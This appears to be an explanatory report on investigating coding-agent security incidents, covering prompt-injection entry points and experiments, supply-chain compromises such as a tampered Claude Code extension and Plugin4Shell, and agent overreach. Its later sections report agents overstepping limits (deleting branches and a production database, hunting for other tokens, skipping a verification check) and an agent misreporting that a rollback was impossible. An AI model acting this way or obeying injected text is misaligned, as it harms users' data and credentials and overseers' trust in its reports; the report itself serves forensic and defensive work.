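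The best-known attack similar to prompt injection is SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command, a visitor can type a fragment of command language and make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the comparison is dangerous because no equivalent fix exists for language models, which only predict the next token and do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Detectors, special training and markings around outside text are attempts to add that distinction. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable, and a language model may be a poor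 choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument concerns the model and doesn't rule out protection elsewhere in the system. David C recommends fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, like those in the harness designs of Joshi and of Eisenach and colleagues.

Planted text is dangerous only because the agent can do things the text's author cannot. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the output overwrote the records.

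Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence. The compiler could not specify which authority to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records could not supply one for them.

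An agent that uploads a key at a stranger's request is also a confused deputy, because it uses its own access to the key on behalf of someone who has none. Its position is worse than that of the compiler, which received the file name from the person who had started it. An agent's model has to infer from a long transcript who is asking for what. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and cites a rule for limiting the damage, which is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads public issue reports would then have no access to the deployment key. This is safe, but inconvenient for a developer who wants the agent to fix a failed deployment.

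Hardy also noted that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra licence. Similarly, strangers' text in an issue tracker may do no harm for months, until the developer gives the agent a new credential. Analysts should therefore review an agent's entry points again whenever its permissions change.

### Where planted text can enter

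Researchers have demonstrated injections through most of the material that a coding agent reads. The last column of the table below describes ordinary use, which will vary between harnesses.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Does the user normally see the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | Yes, but perhaps without reading a long pasted passage |
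| Issues and pull requests | Almost anyone, on a public project | Sometimes; the agent may read comments that the user has not opened |
| Instruction files | Contributors to the project, and authors of files shared online | They can open the file, but may not read it line by line |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Usually not, if the agent finds the page itself |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, or someone who has compromised the tool | Rarely; the harness passes them to the model |
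| Tool outputs | The tool's supplier, and anyone whose data the tool returns | Often only by opening the session's history |
| Error messages | Whoever controls the failing component, and sometimes outsiders who can submit reports | Sometimes, among many genuine messages |

The text a tool returns often comes from people other than the company that runs the tool. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a popular error-tracking service that accepts error reports from outsiders by design. An agent that fetches the unresolved errors also receives any forged ones, and may act on them. Tenet Security, the company behind the research, reported an 85 per cent success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The service was genuine, so an analyst who vetted only the supplier would have missed everyone else who could write to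 its database.

Instruction files have a different weakness because the agent is supposed to follow them. Developers import these files from online collections, one of which had more than 33,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, according to *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues added instructions to run unauthorised commands to such files and tested two code editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with models from 2025. They set the editors to run commands without asking the user, partly because developers often use that setting. Between 41 and 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded. These percentages are now out of date, but the attack is still possible wherever a project uses instruction files from outside.

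### The same text in three places

Where injected text enters can matter as much as its wording. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARI* by putting identical text in different parts of a programming job. Their attacker controls a live part of the software under development, such as a backend service that answers requests from the rest of the application. Another developer's agent has to use that service to do its work. The service can legitimately report its own failures, but it has no authority over the other developer's files and keys. The attack is a failure report that presents an action on those files or keys as part of the repair.

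Fu and colleagues wrote one text for each of three harmful actions: collecting local account information, sending out an API key and changing file permissions. They delivered each text, identical to the byte, in three ways:

- in a debugging document that was there before the session began;
- in a log about the current failure, written independently of the agent's latest action;
- in a diagnostic reply that the service returned when the agent's request failed.

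Each combination ran 15 times on each of two models. Every percentage below is based on 45 runs, and there were 270 runs in all. The underlying task, project, harness and test of success stayed the same, and the keys were fake. The task always required the agent to inspect the relevant material, so the text reached its context every time.

| Location of the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
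|---|---|---|
| Static file | 8.9% (4 of 45) | 2.2% (1 of 45) |
| Runtime log | 35.6% (16 of 45) | 57.8% (26 of 45) |
| Diagnostic reply | 93.3% (42 of 45) | 97.8% (44 of 45) |

For the API key alone, the static file never worked on either model, while the diagnostic reply worked in 14 of 15 runs on each.

The risk depends on more than wording. PIAtlas classifies how injected text is constructed, so it would give all three versions the same label. A threat model that lists "untrusted text" as a single item doesn't distinguish them either, and a test suite with attacks only in static files could make an agent look much safer than it is.

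However, the experiment does not establish a general ranking of entry points. Fu and colleagues phrased their texts as recovery steps for a failure, which look natural in a diagnostic reply but rather odd in a document. This may explain some of the difference, and an attacker targeting a document would presumably write text that fitted it. The instruction files that Liu and colleagues tested were also static, and their attacks succeeded far more often than 9 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, harnesses and texts, but it is a good reason not to class static files as safe.

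The experiment may understate the difference in another respect, because an agent in ordinary use might never open the debugging document but can hardly avoid reading the output of a test it has to fix.

The sample is also narrow, with three texts, one small to-do application and two models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model from the series before GPT-6. The harness was a research tool, and commercial harnesses resisted attacks better. When Fu and colleagues tried a wider set of ten attacks through diagnostic replies, the success rate fell from 84.7 per cent in the research harness to 61.3 per cent in Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 98.0 per cent to 58.7 per cent in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the attacks still worked every time in the commercial products, although the attack on file permissions,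 which had always worked in the research harness, never worked in either.

Combining incident counts is complicated because papers define "direct" prompt injection differently. Fu and colleagues call their attack direct because a live service sends the text in response to the agent's request. Maloyan and Namiot use "direct" only for the user's own input, so the same attack would be indirect under their definition.

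### A public competition

A public competition can show how a model fares against hundreds of determined strangers, which researchers can't show with attacks they choose themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. CAISI, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, puts the number of attempts at more than 250,000 and stresses that participants defeated every model at least once.

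Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one part of the material the agent read. In the 15 coding scenarios, that part might be a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final message showed no sign of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to see only that message, and the full history is too long for most people to inspect.

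Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding had the lowest rate of the three settings, at 2.51 per cent, compared with 3.13 per cent for agents that operate a screen and 4.82 per cent for other tool use. One explanation from Dziemian and colleagues is that their coding scenarios, which used transcripts of real sessions, resembled the models' safety training more closely.

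These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher ones for diagnostic replies, because the denominators differ. Fu and colleagues repeated a few finished attacks, while the competition also counted every failed attempt made while developing one. The condition about the final message lowers the competition's rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on its message. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant to the owner of a leaked key, although the owner can respond quickly if the final message reveals the attack.

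The rules favoured the attackers in other ways. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing anything, knew which action to aim for and faced no filters, because the organisers had asked vendors to switch them off. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning disabled. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They did not test attackers who adapt to the agent's responses over several turns.

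An attack with a low success rate is still a serious risk if it is easy to repeat. With a 0.5 per cent chance each time, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and reuse what works, but repetition does help them. In an earlier experiment on a 2024 model, CAISI found that the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57 to 80 per cent when testers tried each attack 25 times.

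The 44 attacks that defeated Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. So an investigator who finds an injection that worked on one agent should check every other agent that read the same material.

All 13 models date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the original percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

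### What identifies an injection afterwards

To establish that a prompt injection occurred, the developer with the leaked key needs the planted text, some indication of who wrote it, and a test of whether the agent acts differently without the text.

Good logs make the injected text fairly easy to find. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts from a suspicious tool call, goes back to the user's preceding request and picks out the calls in between that did not serve that request. The tool identifies an injection source, such as a web page, and an injection point, the call that retrieved the page. These correspond closely to carrier and entry point. In tests that mixed records of successful attacks with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, it located the injection point 94.17 per cent of the time. This result shows how well the tool finds an injection that exists, but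 is weaker evidence that it would recognise a mistake the agent made without one.

The investigator must then decide whether a suspicious passage is an injection. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) provides a useful criterion, which is whether the passage contains instructions addressed to the agent instead of the ordinary content for that kind of source. A restaurant review with instructions for an AI agent to send an email clearly qualifies. The criterion is less helpful for some material that coding agents read, because an AGENTS.md file is supposed to address the agent, and a genuine error message may include instructions to install something. In these cases, it's better to check whether the source had any authority over the requested action. For example, a backend service may return the reason a request failed, but it has no authority over another developer's keys.

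An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of where a value came from. According to *Agent-Sentry*, agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read but attribute the resulting value to the user's prompt. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), on the forensic use of agent logs, distinguishes tool logs, which can show what the agent submitted and what came back, from explanations, which show only what the agent said. If an explanation cites an input by number, the investigator needs a preserved record that links the number to a document, because even a correct guess would not establish that link.

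David C suggests that organisations may need to log the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. If an attack comes through a live service, the log may hold the only copy of the injected text, because the service can return something harmless when an investigator repeats the request.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) shows how much an investigator can learn from logs. An analyst finds false information in a report by an AI research assistant and considers three explanations: the model invented it, someone manipulated the web pages, or someone poisoned the assistant's stored documents. The analyst can rule out the first two using the session log. But the log does not record individual function calls, which leaves 1,518 places in the program where the poisoned text might have entered. The paper's tool narrowed the search to a single,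 correct candidate in each of eight incidents. It works on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, but does not cover agents whose model chooses the next step, such as coding agents.

Finding out who wrote the sentence is a separate step, and it matters because the sentence may be an honest error, as in the outdated setup guide. A project's version history usually shows which account added a line to an instruction file, and an issue tracker shows which account filed a report, though neither proves who was using the account. For a web page or an error message, the investigator may have only the name of the site or service. Sometimes the content alone nearly rules out an honest error, since a colleague has no innocent reason to tell an agent to send the deployment key to a stranger. A wrong server address is more ambiguous, and the history of the line may be the best evidence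 available.

The remaining test is to remove the text and see what changes. *CausalArmor* (2026) measures the support that a passage X gives to an action Y as

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where C is the context and P is the probability that the model chooses the action. Suppose the model uploads the key with probability 0.8 when the issue report is present and 0.01 when it is absent. With natural logarithms, the report's score is about 4.4. If the probability stays near 0.8 when the investigator removes the user's request instead, the request scores about zero. A high score for outside text and a very low one for the user's request is the pattern that *CausalArmor* associates with injection.

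Investigators often can't see these probabilities, but they can run the step again with fake keys. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats a step and compares the distributions of outcomes. A single repeat would prove little, because a model may respond differently to the same input. Even in the competition, some successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues tried them again on the same model. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a case where a related method worked. After an agent leaked a private address, the method's scores pointed to the tool result containing a malicious email, and to the injected phrases within it. Those phrases were blatant, though, and a careful reader would probably have found them without help.

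A more basic problem is that legitimate information also influences what an agent does. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number. The agent has to look up the number with a tool, so the tool's answer affects the transfer even though the user chose the recipient. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and one necessary value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. In all 24, the action scored as more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

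The removal test can therefore show that a passage influenced an action, but not that the action was unauthorised. *AttriGuard* (2026) accounts for this by counting a tool call as driven by outside text only if the text's influence goes beyond what the user's task warrants, which someone still has to judge.

The test can also miss a real injection. If the same instruction appears in an issue report and in a comment below it, removing one copy may not change the agent's behavior. Removing the whole report also removes the description of the bug, which may itself change what the agent does. It is better to remove only the suspicious sentence and every copy of it.

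Suppose the developer finds a request for the deployment key in an issue report from an unknown account. In repeated runs with a fake key, the agent usually uploads the key when the request is present and never when it is absent. Injection is then by far the best explanation. If the original log contains no tool call for the upload, the developer should instead examine the code that ran during the tests, though planted text may have led the agent to install that code.

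## Identifying compromised dependencies, tools and extensions

In the version of the leaked deployment key example that involves a malicious package, the package uploaded the key without a command from the model, so searching the issue tracker for planted text would find nothing.

### Code that runs and text that persuades

Malicious code in a package can work without changing what the model chooses to do, whereas a prompt injection cannot. A model that runs the tests is wrong about the package, as is any person who installs it without reading the source.

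The two causes differ in whether the harm would still occur if a fixed script replaced the model and made only the tool calls the task requires. The malicious package would still steal the key when the script ran the tests, but the planted issue report would do nothing, because a script cannot follow instructions written in prose.

An investigator can run a similar test on an isolated machine with a fake key. If the suspect package caused the leak, replacing it with a clean copy stops the leak but leaves the agent's tool calls much the same, whereas removing an injected instruction changes the tool calls.

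Malicious code can sit in several places, and they differ in how much of a trace they leave in the agent's log.

| Where the code sits | What makes it run | What the agent's log usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Installing it, or running code that loads it | An ordinary install or test command |
| Tests and scripts in the project | Running the test suite or importing the project | An ordinary command |
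| MCP tool | A call for the tool's advertised purpose | The call and the expected result |
| Skill that includes scripts | The agent using the skill | The skill's use, and perhaps the script's name |
| Editor extension | Starting the editor | Nothing |
| Configuration file | Opening the project, starting a session, installing packages or running tests | Often nothing |

Packages, tests, tools and skills normally need a tool call to trigger them. Extensions and some configuration files run without one, sometimes before the user has typed a request.

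### Configuration files that run commands

Many configuration files can contain commands as well as settings. *Config Files That Run Code*, published in June 2026 by the software security company SafeDep, shows that editors, coding agents and package managers all read such files from a project. Some commands run when a developer installs dependencies or runs tests. Others run when someone opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after a single request to trust the project, which developers tend to accept without reading.

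SafeDep's main example is Miasma, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that affected 121 code repositories. In one public project, it arrived as a change that looked like a routine dependency update from an automated account. The change added six files, five of which existed only to launch the sixth, a program that stole credentials for cloud services, package registries and GitHub. Across the campaign, SafeDep found launchers containing the same short command for seven products: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler.

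The cause was the same for every victim, but the entry point depended on which product read its own file first. Someone who had never used a coding agent could have lost credentials by installing the project's dependencies.

A malicious command in a configuration file is compromised code because, like a hook, it runs regardless of what the model would have decided. Malicious text in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md is an injection, since the model reads it and may or may not act on it. The two kinds of file are easy to confuse because both may sit in the same folder and take effect when a session starts.

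Sometimes the agent's vendor has also made an error. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws involving the settings of Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. The flaws could let a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four were unpatched when the article appeared in September. An analyst should record such a flaw as a weakness in the harness, separately from the cause, because the commands still come from whoever prepared the repository.

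### A tool that does its job and something else

An agent's own log is poor evidence of a compromised tool. Joos and Pradel's patch-checking tool does its advertised check and then deletes a system file. The log contains only a reasonable call and a correct answer, so an analyst who read every line would conclude that the agent had worked carefully.

Defences that read only this log either let the call through or avoided the attack by blocking most of the agent's legitimate work. A monitor of operating-system events flagged the deletion only after the file was gone, but that warning is still good evidence for an investigator.

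The monitor could see the deletion because programs have to make a *system call*, a request to the operating system, to open or delete a file, start another program or use the network. A tool can return a misleading result to the agent, but it cannot delete a file without making a system call, which will appear in a log of those calls.

These logs are harder to read than an agent's transcript. Even a command that lists the contents of a folder produces many system calls, nearly all of them harmless. Whether a call is harmless also depends on the task. Joos and Pradel give the example of writing to the file that sets up a user's command line. An agent adding a folder to the list of places where the system looks for programs needs to do this, but an agent updating a project's README file does not. The investigator therefore has to match each suspicious system call to the tool call that was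 running at the time, and then to the user's request.

Network traffic is also hard to interpret. System calls show only a connection's address and port, and encryption usually hides the contents, so downloading a package and sending out a stolen key can look identical. Joos and Pradel deal with this by routing traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that can read the full request. The developer with the leaked key may have only an ordinary network log, in which case the most useful fact is which process opened the connection. If it was the test run, the code is the likely cause. If it was an upload command from the agent, the investigator still has to find out why the model issued it.

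All this depends on records collected before the incident. Many developers' machines keep no detailed log of system calls, and an investigator usually can't reconstruct one later.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace for the code editor Cursor served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy tried to set up a backdoor that would let an outsider log in to the user's machine. It also sent the attacker information such as the user's name, the machine's name and the names of its environment variables.

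The compromised extension still looked and worked like the real one. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that it matched the normal version, including Anthropic's official program, except for one file in which malicious code ran before the genuine code. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, explains that extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user, so the attacker's code had immediate access to local files without manipulating a model.

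At most 5,000 users requested the affected copies, and some of them may not have received one. On most machines, the attacker could not have logged in, because turning on the remote-login service requires administrator rights that the extension lacked. The extension still installed the attacker's login key, left scripts running in the background and reported to the attacker's server. Uninstalling it did not necessarily remove the key or the scripts. Cursor told users to look for these traces, which would not normally appear in the log of an agent session.

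OpenSourceMalware reported on 30 October that the official extension had been compromised and that its sample came from Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, but it did not yet know how this had happened. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, instead reported that an attacker had used a stolen credential to place malicious copies of the extension directly in the cache from which Cursor served its marketplace. According to Cursor, Open VSX never had the malware and Anthropic did not publish it. Cursor's account is more believable on this point because Cursor had the best access to the relevant systems and attributed the failure to its own marketplace.

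Searches based on early details can also miss infected machines. Cursor's first notice named version 2.1.313 and reported no evidence that other versions were affected, but the November update also listed 2.1.312. A company that searched only once, on the first day, for 2.1.313 could have missed machines infected through 2.1.312.

Cursor removed the copies, took the marketplace offline, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace after checking every other extension. It also worked with a hosting company to shut down the attacker's server.

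The attack began with stored records of coding-agent sessions. Cursor had given Fireworks, a supplier of AI training and inference, a key to these records, and the attacker obtained it after Fireworks exposed it. A few of the records contained users' or systems' credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used these to get further into Cursor's internal tools. Detailed logs help investigators but can also contain secrets, so a threat model should list them as assets to protect.

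A threat model can easily leave out a serious incident like this one. Joos and Pradel assume that nobody has modified the harness, the software around the model, and they exclude attacks that don't use the agent. The tampered extension was part of the harness, and its malicious code ran after the editor started, whether or not the user gave the agent any work. A company that copied their scope would have to cover this incident elsewhere, presumably in its general plan for malicious software.

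### Plugin4Shell

Reviewing a component protects users only if they install the version that was reviewed, and a version number does not guarantee this. Phoenix Security's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* reports that when attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy in 2026, they redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of its GitHub component to malicious code. Developers who requested a familiar version could have received a program that stole their credentials.

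The usual remedy is *pinning*. A marketplace records an identifier computed from the code that somebody reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only code that matches it. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could have supplied different code while the agent reported that it had successfully installed the reviewed version.

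Users of these agents who installed plugins from a marketplace were at risk, even if they chose carefully. Even if an organisation had reviewed, approved and pinned a plugin, the organisation's developers could still have received different code. The attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it, none of which requires the marketplace's operator to be dishonest: the plugin's author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands.

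The missing check belonged in the agent, so the main fix had to be made there. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this fix as a single line that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google decided not to patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by 21 September, and an early-October article by Digital Matters reported no sign of one.

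Anthropic released its fix in June, three months before the disclosure, but the release notes for that version did not mention it. Security teams that relied on release notes to decide on updates therefore had no reason to install it quickly. Digital Matters also found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue that many companies use to plan their updates.

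Researchers found the Plugin4Shell vulnerability, whereas the Cursor case was an actual attack, so analysts should not count them together as incidents. Updating the agent fixes Plugin4Shell for later installations but doesn't establish which code an earlier installation fetched. To find out, investigators have to compare the installed files with the reviewed ones.

### How much of this is new

Developers' machines were attractive targets long before coding agents existed. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need broad privileges and routinely combine components from many sources. One recent attack compromised Axios, a package with about 100 million downloads a week. According to an analysis summarised in the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the attackers changed one line, adding a dependency they had published minutes earlier.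 The poisoned release delivered the same code whether a person or an agent installed it.

AIR's findings on Plugin4Shell establish that marketplaces for plugins and skills have become another distribution channel, with weaknesses that package registries have had for years. AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept, because SafeDep had described Miasma's use of agents' configuration files in June, and AIR's own earlier research covered 925 skills hijacked through the repositories behind them. AIR also sells a marketplace of vetted plugins, so it benefits if customers see the danger as new.

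A better argument for novelty concerns how the agent behaves as a user. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that an agent may act with little or no human review. Gumbley and Ryan worry that people receiving a fast stream of AI output will start approving it without checking. An agent that installs packages all day is also more likely than a person who installs them occasionally to encounter a malicious release in the few hours before somebody removes it.

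This is plausible, but neither Trent nor Gumbley and Ryan measure how often agents and people run malicious code in comparable work. SafeDep reports that almost nobody reviews configuration files, and few developers read the source of every package they install. An agent could read that source in seconds, so a well-designed agent might be more careful than a person. The argument is strongest for agents that run unattended and have permission to install whatever they choose.

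On balance, the cause is the familiar supply-chain problem, and the main difference is where malicious code can enter. This supports Gumbley and Ryan's advice that teams vet MCP servers and instruction files as carefully as they vet libraries. Ordinary supply-chain checks may miss some dangers, such as attackers registering package names that models invent, or secrets that build up in session records.

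### Skills and tool descriptions

Skills can include scripts as well as instructions, so the word "skill" in an incident report does not identify the cause. Joos and Pradel's experiment includes an attack that combines the two. They placed a malicious script on the machine and added text to the task that presented running it as a compulsory check. They offer this as a model of, among other things, a poisoned skill that supplies both a script and the instruction to run it. The attack needed both parts, because the script was the harmful component and the agent would have had little reason to run it without the text.

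When a skill causes harm, an analyst can record it as the carrier and then ask whether its instructions or its code had to be malicious for the harm to occur. Suppose a skill for publishing releases gives sensible instructions, but its script also copies the deployment key. The cause is compromised code, because the model followed legitimate guidance. If the script is clean but the instructions direct the model to send the key somewhere with its ordinary tools, the cause is an injection. If the harm required both malicious instructions and malicious code, both labels are correct.

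Tool descriptions need a slightly different rule, because every supplier writes a description to get its tool used. Joos and Pradel designed their malicious tools to attract calls, but the advertised functions were real. A description that presents a tool as useful for checking patches is advertising, even when an attacker wrote it. A description becomes an injection when it directs the model to do something outside the tool's function, such as reading a private key or running a command through another tool. Most of the malicious tools that Xie and colleagues studied use such injections.

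Some harm can come from both a tool's description and its code. The description might exaggerate the tool's value so much that the model calls it when the task doesn't require it, and the code then does the damage. Comparing the number of calls with the original description and with a plain one would show how much the wording contributed. If the model calls the plainly described tool about as often, the wording made little difference and the code is the main cause.

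### What an investigator should ask

The name and version number inside a package are weak evidence of who published it, since the tampered extension carried Anthropic's name. A stronger check is to compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with one obtained from the genuine publisher, separately from the download. The publishing history can also help. The malicious Axios releases appeared outside the project's normal release process, which was a warning sign before anyone had studied the code. If the fingerprints differ, the investigator still has to work out whether the attacker compromised the publisher, the registry or a later distributor, because each would need a different repair.

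A review needs to identify the exact files it covered, and someone must be able to compare them with the files on the machine. Otherwise, "reviewed" may mean that somebody checked the source code, the description or an earlier version. A review of the patch-checking tool's description would have found nothing wrong. With Plugin4Shell, even a thorough review of the source could have been useless because the agent installed something else.

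The investigator needs a list of processes, file changes and connections, including those from before the agent's first tool call. Otherwise, the investigator will miss extensions and configuration files. The list should also cover activity after the session ends, since the scripts from the tampered extension kept running in the background.

An investigator should check whether the component would also have harmed a human developer. If a person doing the same work would have triggered the same code, the case is an ordinary supply-chain compromise that happened to reach an agent, and everyone who installed the component should be warned. If only agents were at risk, the investigator should look for text aimed at a model or a flaw in the harness, such as a missing check on plugins. The answer can differ between entry points in a single attack, as it did with Miasma.

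The last question is probably the most urgent for the leaked deployment key. If the package sent the key out when the tests ran, it may also have sent out a key belonging to a colleague who ran the same tests by hand that week, and that leak would not appear in any agent log.

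## Identifying mistakes, invented facts and overreach

The developer whose deployment key leaked may find that the model wrote the upload command itself, with no planted text in what the agent read and no malicious code in what the test run executed. If the model was neither misaligned nor tampered with, three explanations remain, and none requires an attacker.

To distinguish between a hallucinated action, an honest mistake about something real, and overreach, an investigator has to work out what the model believed and what the user had permitted. "Believed" here means only the assumptions implicit in the model's text and tool calls.

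| Kind | What the agent believed | What the user had permitted | Which record would show it | The leaked key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated action | An invented thing or fact was real | The task, but nothing involving the invented thing | The full context, which contains no source for the invention | The model made up a server address, and a stranger happened to own it |
| Honest mistake | Something false about a real thing | The same action on the thing the agent thought it had | The resource's true owner or purpose, and what the agent had read about it | The model took an outside server for the company's test server |
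| Overreach | The relevant facts | Less than the agent did | The user's messages and standing instructions, and tool results that gave the agent the facts | The model knew the server belonged to an outside debugging service |

Permission is usually easier to establish than belief, because the user's messages are in the session log.

Many hallucinated actions do no damage, as when an agent tries to delete a file that doesn't exist and gets an error. Harm is more likely when an invented name matches something real, or when the model invents a fact about a real thing, such as a file being left over from an earlier test. Inventing a fact about a real thing is close to an honest mistake. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether anything in the context supported the false belief. Support from an outdated setup guide would make it a mistake, while no support at all suggests hallucination.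 Many cases fall in between, such as a model deleting a folder because its name contains "tmp", and two careful analysts could label them differently.

### Anthropic's incident log

The examples Anthropic has published from its internal log show how much classifying an incident's cause depends on missing details. Anthropic attributes the first three incidents below to overeager behaviour, its term for overreach. It adapted the fourth from the same log.

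| What the agent did | Likeliest kind | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted remote code branches after misinterpreting an instruction | Overreach | Evidence that the model saw only one possible reading of the request |
| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster | Overreach | Evidence that the model did not recognise the token, or thought only the engineer could read it there |
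| Attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database | Unclear | Whether anything the model had read identified the database as production |
| Tried to delete the job whose name best matched "my job" | Overreach or mistake | Whether the search returned one plausible job or several |

The branch deletion is hard to classify because the agent misread the request. A workable rule is to call this kind of case overreach if the agent had reason to notice the ambiguity, because it could have asked the user.

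In what appears to be a fuller version of the same case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a search pattern and issued a delete command. This supports Anthropic's label, because an agent that has just listed remote branches is unlikely to think they are local.

The access token is a weaker case than it first seems. The cluster was internal, so the model may have treated the engineer's own credential as safe there. If other staff could read the file, that was a mistake about a real system, unless the model had that information when it acted, in which case it was overreach. The log entry records the outcome and Anthropic's judgement, but not the evidence needed to tell which it was.

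In the case of the guessed job, the agent queried the cluster before choosing one, so it did not invent the identifier. The classifier's records alone would not show this.

Two other examples from the log are clearer. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In the other, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped verification. Both agents had just seen an error showing the obstacle, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation. The agent that skipped the check might still have thought the check was broken, so its stated reason and the text of the error are worth keeping.

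Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds three attempts that the classifier blocked:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. This looks like overreach unless the model thought the page would be private.
- An agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. This could be either a mistake about what the pods were running or a deliberate shortcut.
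- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, an agent chose a role with full administrative control. The request was clear, so the question is whether the model knew what the role allowed.

None of these incidents is a clear case of a hallucinated action, but such actions may not be rare at Anthropic. An agent that acts on a non-existent resource often gets only an error, which few people would report as an incident.

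Anthropic does not always separate overreach from misalignment either. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, counts "overly agentic behavior" among misaligned behaviours.

### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

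In SaaStr's account, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody may make changes. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. SaaStr had not realised that the app's development and live versions shared one database. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July reporting that the rollback had worked after all.

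In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. The deletion is therefore well established, but its cause is less certain.

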